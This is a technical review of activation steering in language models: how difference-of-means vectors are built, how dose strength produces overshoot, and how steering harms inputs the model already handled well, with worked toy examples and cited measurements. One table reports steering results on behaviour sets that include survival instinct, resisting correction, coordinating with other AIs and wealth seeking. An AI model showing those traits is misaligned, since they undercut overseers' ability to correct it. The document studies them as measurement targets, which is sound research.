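# Dose-response and overshoot when behavioural interventions hit inputs that already comply

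## Steering, strength and inputs that already comply

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while the model is running. An engineer adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the model's internal state, which shifts its output towards a wanted behaviour, such as honesty or the refusal of harmful requests. Engineers usually apply the same vector at the same strength to every input, including the many that the model already handles well. Steering can make the model's responses to those inputs worse.

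Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, built a steering vector to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, less sycophantic, or less inclined to agree with users just to please them. The steered model flattered users less, but it also became less willing to agree that the Earth is round, which it had affirmed before. Buchan presents the result as a case study of one model and one steering method. The underlying weakness is more general because it comes from how engineers make such vectors.

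### From text to activations

Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. *Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) describes the steps. The model first turns each token into a long list of numbers. Many layers then revise these lists based on the surrounding text, so "bank" gets different numbers when "river" is nearby. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the process again. A model asked whether the Earth is round might give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.05, and steering shifts probabilities like these.

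A token's *activation* at a given layer is the vector, a list of thousands of numbers, that represents the token there. Each layer adds its result to the activation it receives instead of overwriting it, so anything an engineer adds at one layer carries forward to all the later ones, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains. The later layers still process what was added, so the same vector can have different effects on the output, depending on the activation it is added to and the computation that follows. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) makes this point about reusing one vector across contexts.

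### Building a steering vector

Steering relies on the idea that many traits people can name correspond, at least roughly, to directions in this space. To find the direction for honesty, say, researchers collect positive examples, which show the behaviour, and negative examples, which show its opposite. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, describe a common format: a multiple-choice question appears twice, once with the letter of the wanted answer at the end and once with the letter of the unwanted one. The researchers record an activation for each version at a chosen layer. They then subtract the mean of the negative activations, μ₋, from the mean of the positive ones, μ₊. The result is the *difference of means*:

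v = μ₊ − μ₋

When the model runs on a new input, the activation h at that layer becomes

h + αv

The number α is the *strength*, or *dose*, and a negative α pushes the activation the other way. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) explain in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that α is hard to choose because the behaviour does not emerge if steering is too weak, and the model's performance breaks down if it is too strong.

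In a toy model, each activation is a pair of numbers. Two negative examples are at (1, 1) and (3, 1), with mean (2, 1), and two positive examples are at (3, 5) and (7, 5), with mean (5, 5). The steering vector v is the difference between the means, (5, 5) − (2, 1) = (3, 4), and its length is 5. An activation's *projection* is how far it lies along v. It equals the dot product of the activation with v, divided by the length of v, which is (3x + 4y)/5 for a point (x, y). The table shows each example before and after a dose of α = 1.

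| Example | Activation | Projection | Activation after adding v | Projection after adding v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | (1, 1) | 1.4 | (4, 5) | 6.4 |
| Negative | (3, 1) | 2.6 | (6, 5) | 7.6 |
| Positive | (3, 5) | 5.8 | (6, 9) | 10.8 |
| Positive | (7, 5) | 8.2 | (10, 9) | 13.2 |

Steering moves the negative examples into the range that the positive ones originally occupied, from 5.8 to 8.2, but it also pushes the positive examples out of that range, even though they needed no change.

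### What the fit leaves out

Im and Li proved that the difference of means is the best single vector for moving negative examples onto their positive partners. It minimises the average of ‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖², the squared distance between a shifted negative activation and its partner. Positive examples enter this formula only as targets, so the fit contains no penalty for what v does to an activation that is already in the right place. Yet evaluators typically add the vector to every test input, however well the model would have done without it. Im and Li found that the vector often made results worse on inputs where the unsteered model already favoured the right answer, even though it outperformed most of the vectors they compared it with over the whole test set.

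One could add the missing penalty by assuming that a share w of inputs already show the behaviour and should stay where they are. Shifting each of these by v adds an error of ‖v‖², and the vector that minimises the combined average error is (1 − w)(μ₊ − μ₋). With w at one half, the toy vector shrinks to (1.5, 2). The negative examples then stop at an average projection of 4.5, short of the positive range, while the positive ones still drift from an average of 7 to 9.5. Shrinking the vector further would reduce the second error but increase the first. Because a constant shift preserves the distance between any two activations, no value of α can close the gap between the inputs that need moving and those that do not.

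A *fixed-strength intervention* applies the same dose to every input and token. The mismatch between dose and need also occurs within a single answer. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) observe that many tokens already agree with the target behaviour and gain little from the intervention.

Prompts and training vary in strength, as steering vectors do. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, distinguish fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights, from prompting, which changes its input, and steering, which changes its activations. An instruction against flattery can be mild or forceful. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares a system message that asks the model to point out errors gently with one that tells it to treat the user's claims as hypotheses. In training, the strength is the size of the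 penalty on flattering answers. Training, too, can change behaviour that needed no correction. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that measures to stop models caving in to users, whether applied during training or afterwards, often also make models less likely to change an answer when the user has supplied real evidence.

### Compliant inputs

A *compliant input* is one on which the model shows the target behaviour (the behaviour the intervention is meant to produce) even without the intervention. If the target is honesty, the remark that the Earth is round is a compliant input for any model that already agrees with it. Whether an input is compliant depends on the model and the wording as much as on the topic. For instance, Buchan's model endorsed users' opinions freely when the prompt cast it as a friend in casual conversation, but hardly ever when the prompt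 was neutral.

The most direct way to check whether an input already complies is to run the model unsteered and read its answer, or to compare the probabilities of the wanted and unwanted answers, as Im and Li did. Another way is to judge compliance from the projection, which is possible before the model has finished answering. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, fitted a boundary between the activations of honest and dishonest responses and treated every token on the honest side as already aligned. In their data the two groups were well separated, even at the level of individual tokens.

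The output and the projection can disagree, however, and how well a projection tests compliance depends on the examples used to build the vector. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, rescaled projections so that the positive examples averaged 1 and the negative ones −1. For behaviours that respond well to steering, the examples clustered tightly around those two values. For other behaviours, they spread out and overlapped, so any boundary will misclassify some of them. Buchan's vector runs from agreement to disagreement, so honest agreement, as in the round Earth example, can look like something to correct along that direction, even though the output is what an honest model should produce. The model did represent flattering and factual agreement differently, but the steering direction overlapped about equally with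 both.

Researchers who study refusal use "comply" to mean doing what the user asks. *Topological Steering* (2026), for example, contrasts harmful prompts that the model refuses with harmless prompts that "elicit compliance". When the target behaviour is refusing harmful requests, a harmful request that the model refuses is a compliant input in this report's sense, and one that it obeys is not. Buchan uses "compliant agreement" in a third sense, to mean going along with the user's opinion.

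### Reversal, lost quality and side effects

Steering an input that already complies can reverse the target behaviour, lower the quality of the answer, or change an unrelated behaviour. These harms need different measurements, and a score for the target behaviour alone can miss the last two.

Reversal means that the steered model shows less of the target behaviour than the unsteered one. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) introduced the term *anti-steerability* for inputs on which a vector has the opposite of its intended effect. Braun and colleagues measured how common this is in Llama 2 7B chat, an older Meta model, across 36 sets of multiple-choice questions. Steering lowered the score of the wanted answer relative to the unwanted one on about a third of the samples, and the share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent between datasets. These figures cover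 all inputs, whether or not they already complied, and a lower score does not always change the model's answer. A compliant start is only one possible cause of reversal. The 2024 paper suggests that some vectors may pick up accidents of the training format, such as whether the wanted answer was labelled A or B.

Steering against sycophancy does not always turn a model against facts. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 3 32B, a larger open model from Alibaba, on eight true and eight false factual claims under a standard anti-sycophancy vector. The model gave the correct fact all 16 times, both with and without steering. The test is small, but it rules out reversal as a general rule.

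The same experiments include a clear case of lost quality. Told that water is a chemical element, the unsteered model correctly replied that it is a compound. Kelkar and colleagues then applied a vector taken from a "Pacifist" persona, at the largest dose in their range, and the model repeated "the truth that is the truth" over and over. The model had stopped answering rather than switched to the false answer, and an evaluator who counted only how often it agreed with the user's mistakes could have recorded an improvement.

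Side effects on unrelated behaviours are harder to notice, because the text stays fluent and the target behaviour may look fine. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models towards dozens of behaviours, one at a time, at doses that did not garble the text, and had another model score every output on 67 behaviours. Of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours they tested, 33 to 50 per cent showed a significant effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. A typical side effect moved the score by 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, whereas random vectors moved it by about 0.007. Some of the effects are odd. In one model, steering towards disclosing uncertainty made answers less thorough, while steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty. An engineer might accept such changes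 if steering made a dishonest answer honest, but on a compliant input the answer was already honest, so the side effects bring no benefit.

### Two senses of overshoot

"Overshoot" can describe a change in the text or a change inside the model. *Behavioural overshoot* occurs when the intervention pushes the output past the wanted behaviour into a worse one, as when a model that should stop flattering starts to dispute true statements. It is one cause of reversal. A vector that merely encodes the letter A can also make the wanted answer less likely, but this is not overshoot because the output never passed through the wanted behaviour.

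*Activation overshoot* occurs when the intervention moves an activation beyond the range found in positive examples. In the toy model, the positive examples have projections of at most 8.2, and steering moves them to 10.8 and 13.2. Eshraghi and colleagues warn that in real models, steering tokens that already agree with the target moves their activations away from the distribution the model was trained on, and that this displacement accumulates over the length of an answer. Detecting overshoot requires measuring the normal range. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used 912,000 sample responses to measure it for the direction that separates a model's default assistant persona from other characters. Its method raises projections that fall below a floor and leaves the rest unchanged.

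Either kind of overshoot can occur without the other. Steering may push an activation well outside the range of the positive examples without changing the most probable next token, so the answer doesn't show it. The answer can also overshoot while the activation stays within that range, if the positive examples represent the target behaviour poorly. Buchan's positive examples were cases of disagreement. Steering could move the activation for an honest "yes" about the shape of the Earth into the middle of that group, and the answer would be wrong even though the activation had not overshot.

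## How one dose acts on different starting points

In the toy model, the steering vector moved every activation by the same amount. But when the model turns activations into probabilities, the same shift can raise the probability of one answer from 20 to 65 per cent and barely change that of another. A *dose-response curve* plots the amount of target behaviour or damage against the dose. Each input has its own curve, and much of its shape depends on how likely the wanted answer was before steering.

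### Two possible answers

Suppose the model can give only two answers to a question, one that shows the target behaviour and one that does not. If the wanted answer has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p). Its *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is zero at 50 per cent, positive above that and negative below. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns log-odds back into a probability. In the simplest model of steering, each unit of dose adds a fixed amount m to the log-odds, so an input with starting log-odds l responds as

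p(α) = σ(l + αm)

With m = 1, a dose of 2 multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, on every input. For an input that starts at 20 per cent, the odds rise from 0.25 to 1.85, a probability of 65 per cent. For one that starts at 98 per cent, the odds rise from 49 to 362, but the probability only reaches 99.7 per cent. An input that starts at 1 per cent also gains little, reaching 7 per cent. The slope of the curve is m·p(1 − p), which is largest at 50 per cent and close to zero at both ends. The dose that brings an input to 50 per cent (similar to the EC50 in pharmacology) is −l/m, or 1.4 for the input at 20 per cent and 4.6 for the one at 1 per cent.

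Real models follow this curve closely over a limited range of doses. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, 2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements, and measured how often its "Yes" or "No" matched a persona such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They changed the starting point by putting up to 128 example answers from the persona in the prompt, and changed the dose by scaling a difference-of-means vector. A formula that added the two effects in log-odds predicted the model's probabilities on held-out doses with a correlation of 0.98. When the prompt contained many examples, the model matched the persona almost every time at any dose in the range, as expected at the flat top of the logistic curve. For traits that the model tended to show anyway, such as an interest in science,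 the formula's correlation was lower, at 0.87.

In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) had earlier derived the same curve as a lower bound. They score behaviour from −1 (always misaligned) to +1 (always aligned). They prove that if steering separates aligned from misaligned answers by a fixed margin in the last layer, the score is at least tanh(cα + arctanh B₀), where B₀ is the score without steering and c is a constant. With two possible answers, this bound is the logistic curve on a different scale, with m = 2c.

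The two-answer model explains why steering helps so little on compliant inputs, but it cannot explain harm, because in this model a positive dose can only make the wanted answer more likely.

### When the model can exaggerate

Harm becomes possible once there is a third answer that lies further along the steering direction than the good one. To see how it would gain, one needs a rule for more than two answers. A model gives each candidate token a score, its *logit*, and the token's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. Suppose the logits depend linearly on the activation. Adding αv to the activation then adds a fixed amount, αM(z), to the logit of each token z, which multiplies its probability by e^(αM(z)) before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one:

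p_α(z) = p(z)·e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)·e^(αM(z′))

Statisticians call this *exponential tilting*. Since v is the mean positive activation minus the mean negative one, M(z) is the average log-probability of z after the positive examples minus its average log-probability after the negative ones. Taimeskhanov and colleagues, who derive the formula, call M(z) the token's log-odds. With two answers, the formula reduces to the logistic curve, and m is the difference between the two answers' values of M.

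Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan, and the target behaviour is candour. The model can point out the plan's one real flaw (good), reject the whole plan (exaggerated) or praise everything (non-compliant). Let M be 1 for the good answer, 3 for the exaggerated one and −1 for praise. Rejection has the highest value because the positive examples consisted of disagreement, and rejection is the most typical kind. The table shows how the intervention affects two inputs, giving the percentage probabilities of good / exaggerated / non-compliant answers.

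| Dose α | Non-compliant input | Compliant input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 / 1 / 89 | 90 / 5 / 5 |
| 0.5 | 22 / 6 / 72 | 85 / 13 / 2 |
| 1 | 34 / 25 / 41 | 71 / 29 / 0.5 |
| 2 | 15 / 82 / 2 | 25 / 75 / 0.03 |

A dose of 1 more than triples the chance of a good answer on the non-compliant input but lowers it from 90 to 71 per cent on the compliant one. At a dose of 2, both inputs mostly produce wholesale rejection, so the dose is too high even for the input that needed steering.

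An answer's probability changes at a rate of p_α(z) times M(z) minus the current average of M over all answers, so an answer gains probability as long as its M is above the average. Steering raises the average by shifting probability towards answers with a high M, and an answer starts to lose probability once the average passes its M. On the non-compliant input, the average starts at −0.76, well below the good answer's M of 1. On the compliant input, the average starts at exactly 1, so the good answer's probability is already at its peak and any dose, positive or negative, lowers it.

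In this example, the probability of the good answer peaks at a dose of α = ¼ ln(n/e), where n and e are the starting probabilities of the non-compliant and exaggerated answers. The best dose therefore depends on how likely these two mistakes are relative to each other, and not on the good answer's own starting probability. For the non-compliant input, the peak is 35 per cent, at a dose of 1.12. For a compliant input that starts at 90 per cent good, 1 per cent exaggerated and 9 per cent praise, the good answer rises to 94 per cent at a dose of 0.55 and falls to 62 per cent at a dose of 2. A compliant input can therefore still benefit from a small dose, but it has less to gain and its peak usually comes at a lower dose.

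### The theory of steering strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved general versions of these results for a simplified language model. In this model, training can set the activation for each context to any value, and a linear map turns that activation directly into logits. The vocabulary is split into separate groups of tokens, called concepts, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token is more likely after a context from its own concept than after a context from any other, and the model has learned the training probabilities perfectly. In their example, the concepts are lower-case, upper-case and Greek letters, and steering towards lower case makes a lower-case letter more likely to follow "ABB".

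Under these assumptions, the probability of almost every token rises to a single peak and then falls as the dose increases from very negative to very positive. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest M, whose probability rises throughout, and those with the lowest, whose probability falls throughout. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower doses than tokens inside it, so there is a range of doses where tokens inside the concept are becoming more likely and those outside it less likely. This range is loosely comparable to a drug's therapeutic window. At higher doses, the distribution collapses onto a few tokens. The dose at which each token peaks depends on the context, which the researchers take as a reason to adjust the dose to the prompt.

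For one version of their training data, they also proved that the probability of target-concept tokens peaks at a positive dose when the context comes from outside the concept. The proof does not cover contexts already inside the concept, which correspond to compliant inputs. In those contexts the average of M starts high. Any target token whose M is below that average is already past its peak, so even a small positive dose makes it less likely. The compliant input in the business-plan example is right at that boundary.

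Summing the probabilities of all the tokens in a concept hides these losses. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the target concept's total probability rises at every dose, following a tanh curve, which is a rescaled logistic function. As in the two-answer model, the curve starts at the concept's log-odds before steering, but its slope can change as the dose increases. In the business-plan example, a target concept of "criticism" would include both the good and the exaggerated answer. On the compliant input, a dose of 1 raises the concept's total from 95 to 99.5 per cent, while the good answer loses 19 percentage points to the exaggerated one.

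Their result for very large doses applies to real transformers because it accounts for normalisation, which the simplified model omits. Transformers roughly divide an activation by its length before each block of computation and before computing the logits. When αv is much longer than the original activation, little of the original remains after this division. In the toy model, the non-compliant activation (1, 1) and the compliant activation (7, 5) point in quite different directions. After adding 100 times the vector (3, 4) and dividing by length, both become (0.60, 0.80) to two decimal places. Later layers cannot restore the difference, because their contributions stay bounded while αv keeps growing. In the limit, every input produces the same distribution over next tokens, which depends on the steering vector and not on the prompt, so the output can worsen most for inputs that began with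 a good answer.

### The cost to each input

Engineers often measure general performance by *cross-entropy*, the average of minus the log-probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that steering raises cross-entropy in proportion to α² when α is small, so doubling a small dose quadruples the loss. Their theorem averages over all contexts, but the same calculation gives a cost for each one. Suppose the next token really does follow the unsteered probabilities p. The tilting formula then makes the expected increase in loss on that input

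ln Σ p(z)·e^(αM(z)) − α·E[M] ≈ ½α²·Var(M)

where E[M] and Var(M) are the mean and variance of M under p. No term proportional to α appears, because the unsteered distribution is by assumption the best possible prediction, and a small step away from the best point costs almost nothing at first. The variance measures how differently steering treats the answers that the model was likely to give.

The formula ranks compliant inputs by how exposed they are. The table compares three of them at a dose of 1. One of the three has five equally likely replies, with M values of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3.

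| Compliant input | Var(M) | Approximate cost | Exact cost | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certain (99.8/0.1/0.1) | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.006 | Good answer falls from 99.8 to 99.3% |
| Fairly certain (90/5/5) | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.24 | Good answer falls from 90 to 71% |
| Five equal replies | 2 | 1.00 | 0.84 | One reply grows from 20 to 64% |

Compliant inputs with many acceptable answers should therefore be more exposed than those with one near-certain answer. A steering vector has little room to change the answer to "What is the capital of France?", whereas a request for advice on a difficult friendship has many good replies, some much closer to the steering direction than others. This is an inference from the theorem. The spread in M matters more than the number of replies, because acceptable replies with the same M have no variance between them. A larger effect also means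 only that the answers have changed. If all five replies are equally good, the user loses only variety, and the damage is serious only if the reply that becomes more likely is a poor one.

When the good answer starts out nearly certain, it takes a larger dose to do harm, but the harm can still occur. In the business-plan example, the exaggerated answer becomes as likely as the good one at a dose of about 1.4 if the input starts at 90/5/5, and at about 3.5 if it starts at 99.8/0.1/0.1. Small losses also add up over a long answer, since the expected loss of a whole text is the sum of the losses at its tokens. At 0.006 per token, the loss over 200 tokens is 1.2, which is more than the loss from the single choice among five replies.

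The calculation treats the unsteered model's output as correct. That is reasonable for compliant inputs, but not for the rest, where steering is meant to change the output. In the business-plan example, the non-compliant input has a variance of 0.5 and therefore a higher loss than the compliant one, yet steering improved it. A quadratic loss on ordinary text therefore measures side effects, and benefit has to be measured separately.

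Wolf and colleagues had already derived a harm that grows with the square of the dose, using different assumptions. They assumed that, on questions unrelated to the target behaviour, steering adds random noise to the scores of the likely answers. If a model answers such a question correctly with probability P₀, their bound on the steered probability, in its tightest form, is P₀/(P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 + kα²)), for some constant k. At a dose where kα² = 1, the bound falls from 50 to 33 per cent for an uncertain answer, but only from 98 to 96 per cent for a confident one. Near-certain answers lose least here too, even though the assumed source of damage is noise rather than a consistent push towards exaggeration.

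### Measured curves

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, using twelve concepts such as joy, evil and sycophancy. As the dose increased, the probabilities of most concept-related tokens rose and then fell, while a few kept rising. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy rose as the dose moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off at large doses, where the output no longer depended on the prompt.

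The tanh curve fitted whole concepts less consistently. At each dose the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and had another model judge whether the concept was present. Most curves were S-shaped, but steering at early layers gave erratic results, and some concepts, such as lying, gave less regular curves. One curve for "evil" rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from texts with words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge had misclassified as evil, and giving the judge a stricter instruction removed most of this rise.

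In other experiments, the target behaviour itself declined at high doses. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, punctuation habits and impersonations of public figures, with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored each response for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question. Trait scores rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell across the whole range, approaching zero at the largest coefficients. A minority of behaviours, mostly matters of style and format, gained from stronger steering.

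Differences in scoring probably explain much of the apparent contradiction between the theory, in which concept probability rises indefinitely, and the other measurements, in which it falls. The judge in the eleven-model tests accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a text that made no sense, so a model repeating "happiness" would count as joyful. Bas and Novak's judge had a separate rubric for each trait and scored how strongly the response showed it. As a text becomes incoherent, it can keep its concept words but stop expressing a personality. Bas and Novak's coherence scores suggest that this collapse explains much of the decline at high coefficients, but the trait scores alone cannot distinguish collapse from exaggeration.

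Coherence and relevance were already falling before the trait peaked, so the dose that gives the strongest trait does not give the best answer. Across all of Bas and Novak's trials, steering gave an average relevance of 44 out of 100, compared with 79 and 82 for the two models they prompted to adopt the behaviour. The location of the peak depended on the vector as well as the behaviour. For a "vegan" persona, vectors built from few examples peaked at lower coefficients than vectors built from many. The distance between positive and negative examples did not predict how well steering worked (a correlation of −0.05 across the 50 behaviours). The dose-response curves pool many questions, so they do not show whether compliant inputs peaked earlier than the others.

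A model's stated confidence can be too low or too high, and both are errors. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, studied models that answer factual questions and then state how confident they are. They built a vector from cases where the model was confidently wrong and subtracted it at the same strength on every question. They measured *expected calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, and the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the confidence in each answer and its correctness (one if right, zero if wrong). The table gives their results on PopQA, a set of questions about facts of varying obscurity. Lower is better for both measures.

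| Dose | Qwen2.5-3B: calibration error | Llama-3.2-3B: calibration error | Llama-3.2-3B: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.492 | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| 0.3 | 0.245 | 0.338 | 0.287 |
| 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| 0.6 | 0.145 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.031 | 0.163 |

Calibration improved up to a dose of 0.5 or 0.6 and then worsened, though it was still far better at the largest dose than without steering. Zhao and colleagues propose two explanations for the decline. Strong steering may disrupt other computations the model uses to estimate confidence, or the vector may only approximate the right direction for each question, so a larger dose would magnify the error.

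Llama's best dose depends on the measure. When the dose rose from 0.5 to 0.6, its calibration error fell by two thirds but its Brier score got worse. A model can achieve low calibration error by stating the same modest confidence for every answer, as long as that confidence matches its overall accuracy. The Brier score also improves when the model is more confident in its correct answers. This suggests that the higher dose corrected the model's average confidence but reduced the differences in confidence between questions. In this task, a correct answer stated with high confidence is the compliant input, and lowering confidence uniformly makes it worse.

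The most direct evidence that a strong dose can reduce compliance that was already high comes from Bigelow and colleagues. Their logistic curve held for doses between about −3 and 3 for some personas and −1.5 and 1.5 for others. At larger doses, up to 10 in either direction, the rate at which the model's answers matched the persona moved towards 50 per cent, even with long prompts full of examples that had kept the rate close to 100 per cent at moderate doses. The matching answer was "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so answers that did not depend on the prompt would match half the time on average, even if the model gave one answer more often. The fall to 50 per cent is therefore consistent with the theory's prediction that the output stops depending on the prompt at extreme doses.

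### What the idealised model leaves out

In the tilting formula, M(z) is the same for every input, so inputs respond differently only if their starting probabilities differ. In a real model, the later layers make the effective push vary from input to input, so two inputs that both start at 90 per cent can respond differently to the same dose. Bigelow and colleagues' close fit does not rule this out, because they fitted their formula to averages over many prompts. They also report that steering had no clear effect in some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct.

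Taimeskhanov and colleagues' assumptions also guarantee that M is positive only for tokens in the target concept, and for all of them. A vector that encodes the letter of the answer choice breaks that guarantee and can lower the probability of the wanted answer even at small doses, whatever the input's starting point. Real contexts also mix concepts, and real behaviours don't correspond to a fixed set of words. Honesty, for example, depends on whether a sentence is true, and the same word can begin an honest answer to one question and a dishonest answer to another.

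The formula contains no mechanism for incoherent text either. It reweights the model's existing candidate answers, and it predicts that the loss keeps growing with the dose, whereas the measured loss levels off. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for incoherence. The study used pairs of completions that differed only in whether they showed a concept. It measured the model's preference for one completion over the other, and its *utility*, the probability that it would produce either of them instead of something incoherent or off topic. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, preference in log-odds rose linearly at small doses, then flattened. Utility was highest near zero dose and declined in both directions. Scaling fine-tuned weight changes up and down produced curves of similar shape, so the pattern is not specific to steering vectors.

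Xu and colleagues attribute the bend to activations leaving the region that the model learned to interpret during training. They multiply the steered log-odds by a factor D(α), which is close to 1 while the activation stays near that region and shrinks as it moves away:

log-odds = (l + αm)·D(α) + b

The factor D(α) multiplies the starting term l as well as the push αm, so a large dose also weakens the input's initial tendency. This is a second way a dose can harm compliant inputs, and it can occur with only two possible answers. With m = 1, b = 0 and D(α) = 1/(1 + α²/25), for example, an input that starts at 98 per cent compliance peaks at a dose of 2.4, and one that starts at 20 per cent peaks at 6.6. At a dose of 20, the first has fallen 18 points to 80 per cent and the second has risen 55 points to 75 per cent, which removes most of the difference between them.

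Their formula fits the measured curves closely, usually explaining more than 95 per cent of the variation. But it has nine adjustable constants for each preference curve and could fit many smooth shapes, so the close fit is better evidence that the formula describes the curves than that a learned region explains them. Compliant inputs can be harmed in two ways, which need different corrections. If the answer collapses because the activation has left the learned region, keeping the activation within its normal range should help. If an exaggerated answer replaces the good one, the activation may never leave that range, and the remedy is a smaller dose or a better direction.

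## Measured harm on inputs that already comply

Most evaluations of steering report one average over all test inputs, which can hide harm to those that already complied. A few studies score those inputs separately, or add a *control set* of inputs on which the model's behaviour should not change. They report losses ranging from a few percentage points to more than fifty, but some may have causes other than an excessive dose.

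### Losses on answers the model already preferred

Im and Li steered layer 13 of a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model from 2023. Their test questions covered seven behaviours, and each offered two answers, one showing the target behaviour. To study compliant inputs, they kept only questions where the unsteered model already gave the target answer the higher probability. They tested four vectors: the difference of means, two from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, and one from a classifier that separates positive from negative activations. The table shows how each vector changed the average probability of the target answer on these questions, in percentage points.

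| Behaviour | Difference of means | PCA of differences | PCA of activations | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | −9.1 | −12.6 | −12.9 | +8.8 |
| Accepting correction | −44.4 | −1.3 | −3.3 | +10.7 |
| One-boxing (a choice in a decision puzzle) | −6.6 | +1.6 | +1.5 | +12.4 |
| Refusal | −33.5 | −7.6 | −11.1 | +2.6 |
| Self-awareness | −20.8 | −19.4 | −19.3 | +1.4 |
| Survival instinct | −53.3 | +6.3 | +6.2 | +7.4 |
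| Wealth seeking | −24.0 | −5.2 | −5.4 | +9.8 |

For all seven behaviours, the difference of means lowered the probability of the target answer and the classifier's vector raised it. Over the whole test set, however, the difference of means did best on every behaviour. It gave the target answer an average probability of 62 to 88 per cent, compared with 40 to 79 per cent for the classifier's vector.

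Im and Li attribute the harm to fitting the vector without accounting for its effect on positive examples. But the classifier's vector helped, even though the classifier was also trained only to tell the two groups apart, without testing the effect of adding its vector to a positive activation.

Another possible explanation is the length of the vectors. Im and Li found that, on the activations for accepting correction, the classifier's vector pointed in a similar direction to the difference of means but was much shorter, so the same multiplier delivered a smaller dose. Help from a small dose and harm from a large one would fit the curves of Xu and colleagues, in which large doses weaken the model's initial preference. The exaggeration described by the tilting formula is a less likely cause here, because the questions offer only two answers, with no more extreme option.

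Length cannot fully explain the harm, since the PCA vectors point in other directions and also did harm on five of the seven behaviours. The two explanations also overlap, because the fit to negative examples sets both the length and the direction of the difference of means. Rescaling the vectors to equal length and comparing their losses on compliant inputs would be a direct test, but Im and Li do not report one.

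The dose used for the table is also uncertain. For the results on all questions, Im and Li used a validation set to choose the best of six multipliers between 0.5 and 3 for each vector. They do not state which multipliers they used for the results on compliant inputs, but they seem to have been different. On accepting correction, one PCA vector gave an accuracy of 62 per cent whether added or subtracted, so the unsteered model probably complied on about 62 per cent of the questions. After a loss of 44 points, the target answer could average at most 56 per cent on those questions. Even a perfect score on the rest would give an overall average of 72 per cent, but Im and Li report 86. The same calculation for refusal gives a maximum of 78 per cent, against a reported 88.

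The losses in the table may therefore come from a stronger dose than the one that did best overall. If so, they show that the difference of means can greatly harm compliant inputs, but not that it did so at the dose an engineer would have chosen.

The model is now three years old, and there appears to be no direct replication on a newer one. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) steered three newer models, including Llama 3.2 3B, towards similar behaviours, but their main score averages over all test questions, so it doesn't isolate the effect on inputs that already comply.

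The nearest recent test found the opposite pattern. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on questions about social bias and safety. Their steering vector was the average difference between correct and wrong answers. Steering shifted the balance towards whichever answer the model initially favoured, so inputs that already complied were not harmed, but inputs that needed correction got worse.

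Yu and colleagues argue that such a vector mainly encodes how likely the model finds an answer, rather than whether the answer is correct. When they built vectors only from questions where the wrong answer was more likely, they pointed almost the opposite way in a two-dimensional projection, although the labels "correct" and "wrong" had not changed. Unlike Im and Li, they used a model with no chat training and measured changes in the log-probability of an answer rather than the probability of a letter. Still, the result shows that a vector fitted to move wrong answers towards right ones does not always harm compliant inputs most.

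### True statements and flattery

Sycophancy tests usually present a model with dubious opinions and count how often it agrees. Buchan's *dual-stance evaluation* also presents the opposite opinion, in a separate conversation. A model that agrees both that cats make better pets than dogs and that dogs make better pets than cats is flattering the user. A model that agrees 90 per cent of the time that books are better than films, but only 16 per cent of the time that films are better than books, has a stable preference. When one of the two statements is true, the true one serves as a compliant input.

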